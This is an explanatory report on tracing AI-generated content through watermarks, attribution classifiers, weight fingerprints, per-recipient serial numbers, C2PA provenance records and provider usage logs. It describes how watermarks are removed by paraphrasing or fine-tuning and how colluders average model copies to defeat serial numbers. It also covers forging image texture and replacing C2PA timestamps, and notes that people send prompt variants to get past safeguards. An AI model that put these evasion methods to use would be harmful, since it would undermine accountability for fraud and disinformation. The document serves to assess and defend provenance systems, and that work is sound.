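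They assume that the attacker can tell whether an altered output is still as good as the original, that small random changes preserve quality often enough, and that a long series of such changes can turn one good answer into practically any other. The attacker keeps the changes that don't lower the quality and discards the rest. Eventually the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers to the same request, regardless of the starting text.

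The detector then has a problem. Most good answers have nothing to do with the key, and it must not flag many of them, or it would also accuse innocent writers. If the final text differs from a random good answer by at most a small amount ε, the chance of detecting it obeys:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + ε

With a false-positive rate of 1% and an ε of 2%, the detector can catch no more than 3% of such texts. The argument does not depend on how the watermark works, so the same limit applies to any design.

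Critics can question both assumptions. Judging quality is easy for a short, familiar answer but much harder for a long program or a specialised technical document, where one wrong change might ruin the result without the attacker noticing. Good answers may also fall into separate groups, so that an attacker making small changes couldn't get from one group to another. If a question has only a few good answers, the attacker has few alternatives, but there is also little room to embed a watermark. Zhang and colleagues reply that an attacker could satisfy both assumptions with models weaker than the one that wrote the text. They demonstrated the attack on several existing watermarks.

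The theorem rules out a watermark that works against everyone, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one that works against people who make no effort to remove it. Many users will never paraphrase an output or retrain a model, so a watermark can still identify what they produce. Serial numbers on guns are useful in much the same way, because they help trace guns when nobody has removed them.

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows little enough about what good text looks like can't remove their mark from a model's weights without damaging its output. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' seemingly opposite conclusion, which assumes an attacker who can recognise good text. That assumption seems more realistic now that capable models are free to download. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, 2,500 steps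 of full fine-tuning on web text cut detection of Christ and colleagues' mark from 98% to 23%, at 5% false positives.

Shekhar and colleagues tried for a more modest guarantee. They derived a formula for the largest share of marked texts that OpenStamp could miss after a change of known size to the model's token scores. The formula is valid, but it gave 100% in all eight of their test cases, including the two unmodified models, where the detector had missed only 5% and 15%.

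## Can an output be matched to one model, or to one copy of it?

A watermark helps trace an output only if a developer added one and nobody has damaged it since. Models also leave unintended marks on their outputs, much as pistols leave marks on bullets, and researchers can use these to guess which model produced a text or picture. The guesses are good when there are only a few candidate models and the researchers are familiar with them. Telling copies of the same model apart requires a deliberate mark that is different for each recipient.

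### Marks nobody planted

To find these marks, researchers collect outputs from several models and train a classifier to predict which model wrote each one. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five chat systems. Its classifier was right 97.1% of the time, according to a summary in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), whereas guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the words of each answer were put in random order, so word choice carries much of the signal. Headings, lists and other formatting were enough on their own for 73.1% accuracy.

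In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the signal survives editing. They put 799 prompts to eight models from different families, then removed clues from the answers in stages. Random guessing would identify the right model 12.5% of the time.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original answers | 81.4% |
| Answers without their opening and closing words, formatting, capitals or punctuation | 67.0% |
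| Answers that another model had fully paraphrased | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased answers with the same clues removed | 55.9% |

Paraphrasing reduces this method's accuracy less than it does that of many watermarks, though choosing among eight candidates is an easy test. With only 50 words of the most heavily altered text, accuracy fell to between 22% and 27%. Accuracy also depends on the task. In a separate test on unaltered answers, the classifier identified the model 95% of the time when the prompt asked for an argument or advice, but only 36% when it asked the model to rewrite something. A fraudster's email is therefore probably harder to match to a model if the model only polished it than if the model wrote it from scratch.

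Pictures are easier to match to a model. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, cut each picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, used a small neural network to classify each square by generator, and combined the results. This method identified the right generator for 98.9% of pictures from a set of 25 generators, and for 95.0% from a more varied set of 27. It relies on fine texture that people usually can't see, and is least accurate on heavily blurred pictures.

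That texture can also be forged. Livne and colleagues took it from a generated picture and added it to a real photograph. As they strengthened the texture, the network increasingly attributed the photograph to the generator. They did not test the network against somebody deliberately trying to fool it.

### Five known models, or thousands of unknown ones

A classifier of this kind chooses from a fixed list of candidates, and its accuracy is how often it chooses correctly when the right answer is on the list. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes as texts differ more from the training examples. They trained a separate version of a language model on text from each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) and attributed each new text to the family whose version predicted it best. The method was right 99.7% of the time on familiar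 subjects and model versions, 98.0% on new subjects, 84.3% on new versions of the same families, and 74.3% when both the subject and the version were new. They left families outside the list to future work.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Frontier models need only one text*, giving AI models a single text and asking which model had written it, without listing any candidates. The texts came from 34 models from 11 labs. The best detector, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right lab for 59.9% of the texts and the exact model for 10.7%. It named the right lab for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35.1% of texts from the other eight labs, which include makers of many open-weight models. It also did badly on models too new for it to have learned about, naming the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts from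 models released in 2026.

Many of the errors were consistent with distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The three best detectors attributed to Claude at least 89% of texts from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models. An investigator who trusted these detectors would have sent Anthropic a request about text its model did not generate.

The answer can depend on which models are on the candidate list. When Ko and colleagues allowed only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidates, their method found that 85% of texts from an earlier Kimi model, K2.6, most resembled Claude. In the other study, Fable 5.2 could name any developer, and it correctly attributed 77% of K2.6's texts to its maker, Moonshot. Ko and colleagues present their result as a resemblance, not as proof of origin, but a reader who saw only the percentage could easily miss the difference.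 Their method can also answer "none of these", and it did so for 68% and 75% of texts from two models with no reported link to the three families. It assigned the remaining 32% and 25% to a family that apparently had nothing to do with them.

Open-weight models make attribution harder because most of the possible sources are closely related. Livne and colleagues report that model-sharing sites host hundreds of thousands of distinct versions. When their network was given pictures from unfamiliar fine-tuned versions, it attributed them with high confidence to a related model it had been trained on. The network can learn a new generator in under two minutes, but only if somebody supplies sample pictures, which nobody can do for a version that exists only on one person's computer. Text attribution has the same weakness. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) reports that its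 method's errors were concentrated among models of the same family, and Sun and colleagues could tell four sizes of one model apart only 59.8% of the time.

Modarres and colleagues used a classifier to compare Llama models two at a time. It picked the right one in 61% to 72% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Even 72% would be far too low for a large search. If 28% of wrong candidates outscored the right one, a search of 1,000 related models would rank about 280 of them ahead of it. Similar pistols caused the same problem in the gun databases. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model and applied the change at a series of strengths, the resulting versions were even more alike, and the classifier could barely tell each one from the one before.

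Unplanted marks are therefore most useful as a lead to a well-known lab or model family. They may well show that a picture came from a model in the Stable Diffusion family, but are unlikely to show which of the thousands of models in that family made it.

### Testing a model's ancestry

Investigators can learn more if they have a suspect model, or at least access to a service that runs it. They then need to determine whether it descends from a particular released model.

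Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to answer it without planting anything. Models remember the text they saw late in training slightly better than the text they saw early. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random and an unrelated model has no reason to reflect it. The test is a rank correlation:

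φ = ρ(log p(xᵢ), tᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the suspect model gives to training example i, and tᵢ is that example's place in the original developer's training run. If the models are unrelated, φ should be close to zero, and the researchers can calculate exactly how often chance would produce a larger value. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open model families Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million tries.

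A variant works on text alone. The developer repeats the last part of the training run, perhaps 1% of it, several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the suspicious text is unusually probable under the original model compared with these reruns. A few hundred tokens can be enough, whereas testing without the retraining took several hundred thousand. This is the most promising method here for an isolated text from an open-weight model, because its false-positive rate doesn't depend on assumptions about how other models write. But someone must already suspect the right model and have the order of its training data, and a positive result means the text could have come from that model or any of its descendants.

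For other tests, the developer trains the model before release to give a particular response to each of many secret prompts. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, chose responses that were sensible but uncommon. For each prompt, they excluded the most likely next tokens, which together had 80% of the probability, and picked at random from the three most likely that remained. They planted 24,576 of these prompt-response pairs in Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of quality. In a model with 8,192 pairs, more than 60% survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions.

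If a tester sends M secret prompts and requires more than m of the planted answers, the chance of wrongly accusing an unrelated model is limited by:

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

Here k, the number of tokens the developer chose among, is three. With 100 prompts and a threshold of 60 answers, the limit is below one in a million. But each prompt may work only once, because a company that learns of it can block it.

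The mark can also be in the weights themselves. In Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, a secret key selects groups of weights and gives each weight a sign, plus or minus. Each group stores one bit:

z = Σ φᵢWᵢ

Wᵢ is a weight and φᵢ is its sign. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0. To write a bit, the developer changes many weights slightly until the total is far enough on the correct side of zero that later changes to some of the weights seldom flip the bit. Zhang and colleagues recovered every bit after three rounds of full fine-tuning, with a new contributor adding a mark after each round. These marks survived fine-tuning much better than the output watermarks did, but the largest model tested was small, at 1.3 billion parameters, and very aggressive fine-tuning cut the share of correct bits to 78%.

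These marks don't help trace a fraudulent email whose source is unknown. The planted answers appear only when somebody sends the model the secret prompts, and the sender of the email had no reason to do that. LineageMark's detector needs the model's complete weights. The marks are like the serial number on a pistol's frame, which doesn't help police who have only a cartridge case. They would be useful if a search turned up a suspect's computer, or against a company running somebody else's model as a public service.

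### A serial number for each download

Downloaded copies of a model are normally identical, but a developer could give each recipient a slightly different file. Training a separate version for everyone would be too expensive. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a method that instead trains a set of small add-ons once and merges a different combination into each copy. Each add-on stands for one digit in one position of a code. With eight positions and six possible digits for each, 48 add-ons are enough for about 1.7 million codes. A secret prompt makes the model send its tokens to particular experts, the sub-networks described earlier, and the choice of experts reveals the digit. In the paper's tests, querying the model identified the right recipient at least 98.8% of the time, and inspecting its weights did so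 up to 100% of the time.

The scheme is meant for a company with a known list of licensees. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and a copy was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. A serial number could have shown whose copy leaked, but not who downloaded it, because every downloaded copy would have had the same number. A gun trace also stops at the first buyer, but unlike a pistol, a file can have millions of owners at once.

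Giving each copy its own serial number would be even harder for a publicly released model. The developer of a popular model such as gpt-oss-120b would need to produce millions of different files and reliably check who received each one, or the serial number would lead only to a throwaway account. Sites that offer further copies would have to stop or do the same checks. Liu and colleagues' scheme, like OpenStamp, also depends on keeping the original weights secret.

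Recipients can also compare their copies, since any difference between two files is probably part of a mark. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes hiding the mark by adding noise to other weights, so that the copies also differ in many irrelevant places. Nasery and colleagues instead let the copies share some of their planted answers. They assign the answers at random, and in their main test each copy had about a 24% chance of getting each one. Suppose there are 2,048 planted answers, and three recipients work together and refuse to reply whenever their copies disagree. About 29 of the answers will be in all three copies, so the group can't find them by comparison. An innocent recipient's copy will contain only about seven of those 29, so the test still points to the group. In simulated attacks by three recipients out of 2,048, the researchers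 identified at least one of the three nearly every time.

Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of planted answers that guarantees success grows in proportion to:

2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ)

K is the size of the group, N is the number of copies and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The requirement less than doubles when the number of copies rises from 2,048 to a million, but it grows more than 700-fold when the group grows from three conspirators to five. Nasery and colleagues doubt that large groups would form, because running five models for every question costs five times as much as running one. Their doubt is reasonable for rival companies, but someone could instead average the weights of five copies into a single model, which costs no more to run than one copy. Liu and colleagues designed their codes to survive averaging, but only up to a group size that the developer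 chooses in advance. If the model is released publicly, one person could form the whole group by downloading it under several names.

### Testing a million keys

These serial numbers still don't appear in ordinary output. *SAEMark* (2025) describes how to encode a user's identifier in the text by choosing among several model outputs, but anyone running a private copy can skip that step. Tracing a text to one copy would need a watermark embedded in the weights, with a different key for each recipient. GaussMark could in principle do this with little effort, since each new key is just a new set of random numbers to add to the weights. Averaging the weights of several copies would be a serious threat, because averaging ten would leave each copy's mark at a tenth of its strength.

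Suppose the marks survived anyway. The developer would have to test a suspicious text against every key, and each test is another chance to accuse somebody wrongly. If each key has a false-positive rate of α and there are N keys, the chance of at least one false match on an unmarked text is:

1 − (1 − α)^N ≈ N × α

At the usual false positive rate of 1% per key, testing a single innocent text against a million keys would produce about 10,000 false matches. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the rate per key, α, must be 0.01 divided by 1,000,000, or one false match in 100 million tests. The formula assumes the tests are independent, but N × α is an upper limit on the overall rate even if they are related.

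Searching many keys requires a longer text than testing one, but the length can still be practical. In the earlier green-list example, where 45% of tokens were green instead of 25%, a typical marked text would need roughly 35 tokens to pass a 1% test for one key and about 170 for a million keys. If fine-tuning weakened the mark and reduced the green share to 30%, the million-key search would need roughly 2,500 tokens, far more than most emails contain.

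The same calculation applies to marks in the weights. Zhang and colleagues accepted a match if at least 24 of 32 bits were correct, and one of their 200 tests with a wrong key passed, which is close to the 0.35% rate expected by chance. That rate is tolerable in a dispute between a few contributors, but a search through a million keys would produce about 3,500 false matches. Keeping the chance of any false match in that search below 1% would require 31 correct bits, but compressing the model to 4 bits per weight left some marks with only 29. A 512-bit code, which the researchers also tested successfully, would solve this because about 320 correct bits would be enough.

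Confirming an error rate of one in 100 million would take about 300 million tests without an error, not 200. A developer would therefore have to rely on the mathematics, which holds only if the keys are truly random and the detector works as designed. An investigator who already had ten suspects from other evidence could accept a much higher error rate per key, because only those suspects' keys would need testing. With an error rate of one in 1,000 for each key, the overall rate would be 1%.

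## What does provenance metadata prove, and how often does it survive?

A search through a million watermark keys will sometimes implicate the wrong person by chance. Provenance metadata carries almost no such risk, because anyone can check the signature on the record. But the record is only attached to the file, so it can be removed without altering the picture, which is not possible with a watermark.

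The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its records, known publicly as Content Credentials, are mainly for images, audio and video. PDFs and Office documents can also hold them, but plain text has nowhere to put them, so C2PA can't help trace the text of a fraudulent email.

### Building and checking a record

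C2PA calls the record a manifest. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes how hardware or software called a "claim generator" assembles one. The claim generator starts with assertions, which are individual statements such as "an AI model created this picture". One assertion contains a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel produces a completely different hash, so the manifest matches only that exact file.

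The claim generator then lists the assertions in a claim and signs it with a private key, a number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes an assertion afterwards, the check fails.

A signature shows only that somebody with the key signed the claim. To link the key to a name, the signer gets a certificate from a certification authority, which first confirms the signer's identity. Secure websites use much the same arrangement, according to C2PA's explainer. But people can issue certificates to themselves, so the programs that check records, called validators, need a trust list of the signers and authorities they accept.

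Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from C2PA's co-founder Microsoft, set out what a validator does. It confirms that the file contains a signed manifest, checks the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on the trust list. It then computes the file's hash again and tests whether:

hash of the file now = hash in the signed manifest

### One picture's journey

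When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street, OpenAI's software writes a manifest that includes a standard term for AI-generated media, adds the image's hash, and signs the manifest as OpenAI.

The user then crops the picture in Photoshop, which supports C2PA. Cropping changes the pixels, so the first hash no longer matches. Photoshop therefore adds a new manifest to the existing one, as C2PA's developer guidance describes. The new manifest has its own hash and Adobe's signature, and the old one remains as part of the file's history.

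Finally, the user posts the picture to a social platform. Platforms often shrink or recompress uploads, which changes the file again. The old record then fails validation because its hash no longer matches, unless the platform has discarded the record, in which case a validator has nothing to check. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms look into adding their own manifest after such changes, which would keep the chain intact.

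### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves who signed which statement about which file. If the flood picture has OpenAI's signature, an investigator can be fairly sure that OpenAI's system handled it, and knows which company to ask. ATF uses a gun's serial number in the same way when it starts a trace by contacting the maker.

The record does not normally show who typed the prompt. The signer is usually a company or a device, and C2PA leaves it to other specifications to define how a record should identify a person. But a record can still contain a name. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) relays a warning from the human rights group WITNESS about a film-maker who wants to leak footage anonymously. Her C2PA-enabled software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, and a signed record could expose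 her by including the details that would most help an investigator.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signed statement is true. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that the standard is not built for fact-checking. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a picture can have a valid record that doesn't mention AI while a watermark in its pixels indicates that AI made it.

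Even an accurate provenance record can mislead. Young and colleagues describe someone using an AI tool to erase a trivial detail from a genuine news photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture, but if a platform shows only a short "AI" label, the whole photograph looks fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the edits are, with a thumbnail of the original where possible.

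### When a signature can't be trusted

Nikon released C2PA signing for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and had confirmed a fault in it by 4 September. Adam Horshack, a Nikon Rumors contributor, had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he then got a signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane.

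Nikon suspended the service, but that only stopped more owners from installing certificates. It later emailed customers to say it would revoke every certificate it had issued (the email is reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*). Revoking them was the right response to the fault, but it also cast doubt on genuine photographs that owners had already signed.

Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for the revocation, and some didn't. In November 2025, months after Nikon had revoked the certificate, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested a forged Nikon image for *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

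C2PA made it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. It also prohibits downloadable lists of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues, including a researcher from the US National Security Agency, argue that such a list would protect privacy better than the online query C2PA allows.

The researchers also found other problems that matter for tracing. Somebody can replace the trusted timestamp on a record without breaking the signature, which could send an investigator to the wrong day in a provider's logs. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location outside the protected part of the file, and a validator displayed a false location that the researchers had inserted. Records can also expire. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025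 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Expiry matters for election records because US law requires officials to keep some of them for 22 months.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets none of its security goals. That is a harsh summary of their evidence, which depends heavily on validators accepting compromised keys. None of their four main examples alters the protected part of a picture signed with an uncompromised key. Their advice not to rely on C2PA yet for legal evidence still seems right, because a court would need to know whether the key had been compromised.

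Microsoft's researchers are more hopeful. They say C2PA's conformance program, which certifies products, helps make records trustworthy. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that no one examines the product or its source code. C2PA adopted some of the group's suggestions in version 2.3 of the standard, in January 2026, but the group says version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of its concerns.

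### How many records survive a social platform?

The most direct test is reported in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. No platform kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

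Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, has run two larger audits of whether platforms label AI content. A label does not show that a file's provenance record survived, because the platform may have discarded the record after using it to add the label, or may have labeled the file on other grounds.

| Test | Material | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | One Sora video | 8 | No platform kept the record; one disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic |
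| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts of AI images and videos | 5 | Platforms labelled 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos | 5 | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third; Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) |

The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that every platform except Instagram had improved. The test files came from tools made by Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have promised to mark their output, so labelling rates for all AI content are presumably lower.

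Much of the failure came from incompatible formats. IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, explains the results in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. OpenAI and Google put their AI disclosure in a signed C2PA manifest, while Meta used an ordinary unsigned tag. LinkedIn read only the manifests, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Instagram apparently read only the unsigned tags. Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret the more complex manifests that Google used.

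LinkedIn's 67% is consistent with missing every file from one of the three companies and detecting all the rest, if the test files were split equally among them. Engineers could fix that sort of failure fairly quickly. The unsigned tags are less useful to an investigator even when a platform reads them, because anyone can edit them.

Some files never had a record. The Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. A forum post, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, describes tests in which ordinary Sora videos had C2PA data only when the user downloaded them without the visible watermark. These were one person's tests, but a record may well be missing because the provider did not attach one.

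Platforms have since announced changes. TikTok took a seat on C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026) reports that in November X was testing a way to detect and tag AI posts automatically. Neither announcement shows that provenance records now survive upload. The Post's test needs repeating because it covered only one clip and is a year old.

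Platforms that discard provenance metadata may still have read it first. Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it only internally. An investigator could ask the platform what the metadata showed, if the platform kept a record of it.

### Why a missing record proves nothing

Outside social media, provenance records are still very rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, which reports the results of web crawls up to July 2026, found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%). Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. Thirteen manifests were valid, one no longer matched its image and one had an expired certificate. The crawl can't distinguish images that lost a record from images that never had one, and an investigator looking at a single image usually can't either.

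If 95% of AI images and 99% of real photographs had no provenance record, finding no record would make an image very slightly more likely to be a real photograph. A missing record would be suspicious only if nearly all real photographs had one.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) observes that users can remove the provenance record before posting, and that deterring them would mean treating unmarked content as suspect. For that to be fair, everyone would have to attach records to genuine content too. Young and colleagues worry about people who can't, such as a bystander who films an atrocity on a phone without C2PA. If viewers come to expect a record, they may dismiss that footage as fake.

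### Recovering a lost record

A provider can keep a copy of each manifest in a database and hide the copy's reference number in the picture as a watermark. If a platform discards the metadata, a detector reads the number and retrieves the stored manifest.

OpenAI has begun combining metadata with watermarks. Its *Advancing content provenance* acknowledges that resizing, screenshots and format changes can destroy metadata, and says the company is adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer service. A watermark that identifies only the provider is less useful than a reference number, because the investigator must still find the right record some other way.

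A provider can also store a fingerprint of each image. Unlike the hash in a manifest, a fingerprint (or "soft hash") stays the same or nearly the same after small changes, because the software computes it from a simplified version of the picture. To find the source of a suspicious image, the provider computes its fingerprint and searches for close matches. This method doesn't rely on a hidden mark that somebody could remove, although somebody could alter the picture enough that its fingerprint no longer matches.

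Different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so a larger database produces more false matches, just as testing more watermark keys does. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the candidates, which requires storing at least a thumbnail of every image along with its fingerprint. They consider fingerprints useful for forensic work but not reliable enough to show results to the public.

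Recovering a manifest through a watermark also has limits. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from the three methods, assuming that a provider had created and signed the image on its own secure servers. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all 20 the file's hash still matched a manifest, either attached to the file or retrieved through the watermark. If a platform has recompressed the image, the hash won't match. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the investigator has to compare the images to see what changed and to make sure nobody copied the watermark from another image.

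A probable match would often be good enough for tracing, because an investigator can use it as a lead even if it is too weak to justify a public label. But providers control the databases and often the detectors. In 2025, the Post reported that OpenAI's detector for the hidden marks in Sora videos was for internal use only.

### Records from a private copy

The model's weights produce the picture, but everything above depends on a separate program that writes and signs the manifest. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with a program that writes no manifest, so there is no record to strip. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to lack such disclosures. A company hosting the same model could still sign its output.

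Local programs could write a record by default, and many honest users would probably leave the setting on. Making that record trustworthy is harder, because the owner of an ordinary PC can alter any program on it, including the claim generator. Security hardware can stop the owner from copying the private key, but is much worse at stopping an unauthorised program from using it to sign something false. Phones are better protected because they can shield the signing program from the owner and confirm to a server that nobody has modified it.

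Since C2PA version 2.3, certificates can indicate how secure the signing environment was. A validator could therefore show that a record signed on a personal computer deserves less trust than one signed on a company's servers, but platforms have not yet agreed on how to display the difference.

Lost metadata can't be recovered for pictures made with a private copy of a model either, unless the copy's owner registers each picture. Otherwise, no provider has seen the picture, so no database has its manifest or fingerprint. A watermark built into the model's weights, such as Stable Signature, might still identify the model, but it puts the same code in every picture, so it can't link a picture to its own record.

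## What can usage logs show, and where do they stop?

A usage log stays with the company that ran the model, so cropping a picture or rewording an email doesn't damage it. It can also link an output to an account, which most watermarks can't. But it is useful only if the company kept it and an investigator can find the right entry.

### What providers keep, and for how long

Software developers usually reach a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. By default, OpenAI logs these requests to look for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the logs to protect itself or others from harm. A log can include the prompt, the response and the results of classifiers, programs that flag possible misuse. Some features also store conversations until the customer deletes them.

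OpenAI lets approved business customers choose zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and responses out of the logs. It treats account details, billing and usage statistics as a separate kind of data, so it could presumably still tell police who the customer was and how heavily they used the service, but not what they asked for. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

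People who use a chatbot directly get different terms. If a user deletes a chat with Claude, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days, according to the company's *How long do you store my data?* If automated systems have flagged the chat as breaking the rules, though, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Records therefore last longest for requests that looked harmful at the time. A request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks like ordinary office work even when the invoice is fake. If the fraudster deletes that chat, the text may be gone within a month, whereas gun dealers keep their sales records for decades.

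In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most capable models be kept for at least 30 days, even for businesses that previously had no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests, as when somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The policy covers Claude Fable 5.2, the current public model of this class, although Anthropic offers some businesses zero retention for a limited time, according to its *Covered Models*.

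### How police get a log

OpenAI requires a subpoena, court order or search warrant before it gives US authorities a user's account details, and a warrant or its equivalent before it gives them prompts and responses (OpenAI, 2026). It can disclose data without these in an emergency that threatens someone's life or risks serious injury. Users in most of Europe deal with OpenAI's Irish company, so police there usually need their government to send a request to Ireland's. OpenAI normally tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids it. Anthropic has similar rules. Lawyers in private lawsuits can also request records from OpenAI, under a separate procedure it published in April 2026.

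Police who aren't ready to apply for a warrant can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90. If they ask 29 days after an API request, they have until about day 209 to get the warrant, but if they wait until day 31 to ask, the prompt may already have been deleted.

A more basic obstacle is that the request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A detective who has only a suspicious text can't do that, just as police who have only a cartridge case can't give ATF a serial number. OpenAI could in principle search its stored responses for the text, but its policy doesn't offer police this search, so the detective first needs something that identifies the account, such as an email address the suspect used.

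The companies receive few requests for services of their size. The table excludes US national security requests, which they report only in broad ranges.

| Company and period | Account details | Prompts and responses | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 requests, data disclosed in 146 | 75 requests, data disclosed in 62 | 10 requests, data disclosed in 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 requests | 146 requests | 28 requests |
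| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 requests, data provided in 7 | 2 requests, data provided in both | None |

The 2025 figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Requests for account details nearly tripled in half a year, so police are evidently learning that they can request them.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse cases, about 160 for every government request it received. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it.

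For most other misuse, the usual result is a closed account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same six months for breaking any of its terms, including its rules on where people may use Claude. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so its first reading of the evidence was sometimes wrong.

### From an account to a person

The best public evidence of what usage logs can reveal comes from AI companies' own misuse reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes three accounts used to plan propaganda campaigns for Iranian state bodies. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, and the users hid their location with virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers. But they repeatedly told Claude their location, institution and job. Some of their documents had the institution's name in the footer.

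A log of this kind shows what users typed, which may be false, so Anthropic checked their claims against public sources about the people involved. In one of the three cases, it also used technical data from the account to support a link to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory. If the users had said less about themselves, the log might have led only to a borrowed phone number.

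In another case, Anthropic banned four accounts whose users were producing material for Russian state media and matched their output to published texts, including a Sputnik Africa post on X that was identical to text from Claude. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a full trace from an output to an account, but Anthropic appears to have found the accounts first and then looked for their output online. Police who start with a harmful text have to search in the opposite direction, through everyone's chats. Anthropic also couldn't tell how much of the outlets' total output had come from Claude.

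A search of usage logs can start from outside evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account opened with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a tip from WhatsApp led to a network of scammers who OpenAI judged were very likely in Cambodia, probably in or around the city of Poipet. Their chats mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars, which OpenAI couldn't verify. Other chats mentioned debts, detention and attempts to escape, so some of the scammers may have been working under threat. OpenAI couldn't determine whether any particular person was, which a court would need to know before deciding how far that person was to blame.

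Identifying the person does not establish whom they were working for. Anthropic traced a fake-news operation in Bangladesh to one person who had rotated through 29 accounts. All the stories favoured the Awami League, a political party, but Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for them.

The companies reported these successes themselves, and outsiders can't check the logs. These are also the cases with the most evidence. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, choosing ones with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

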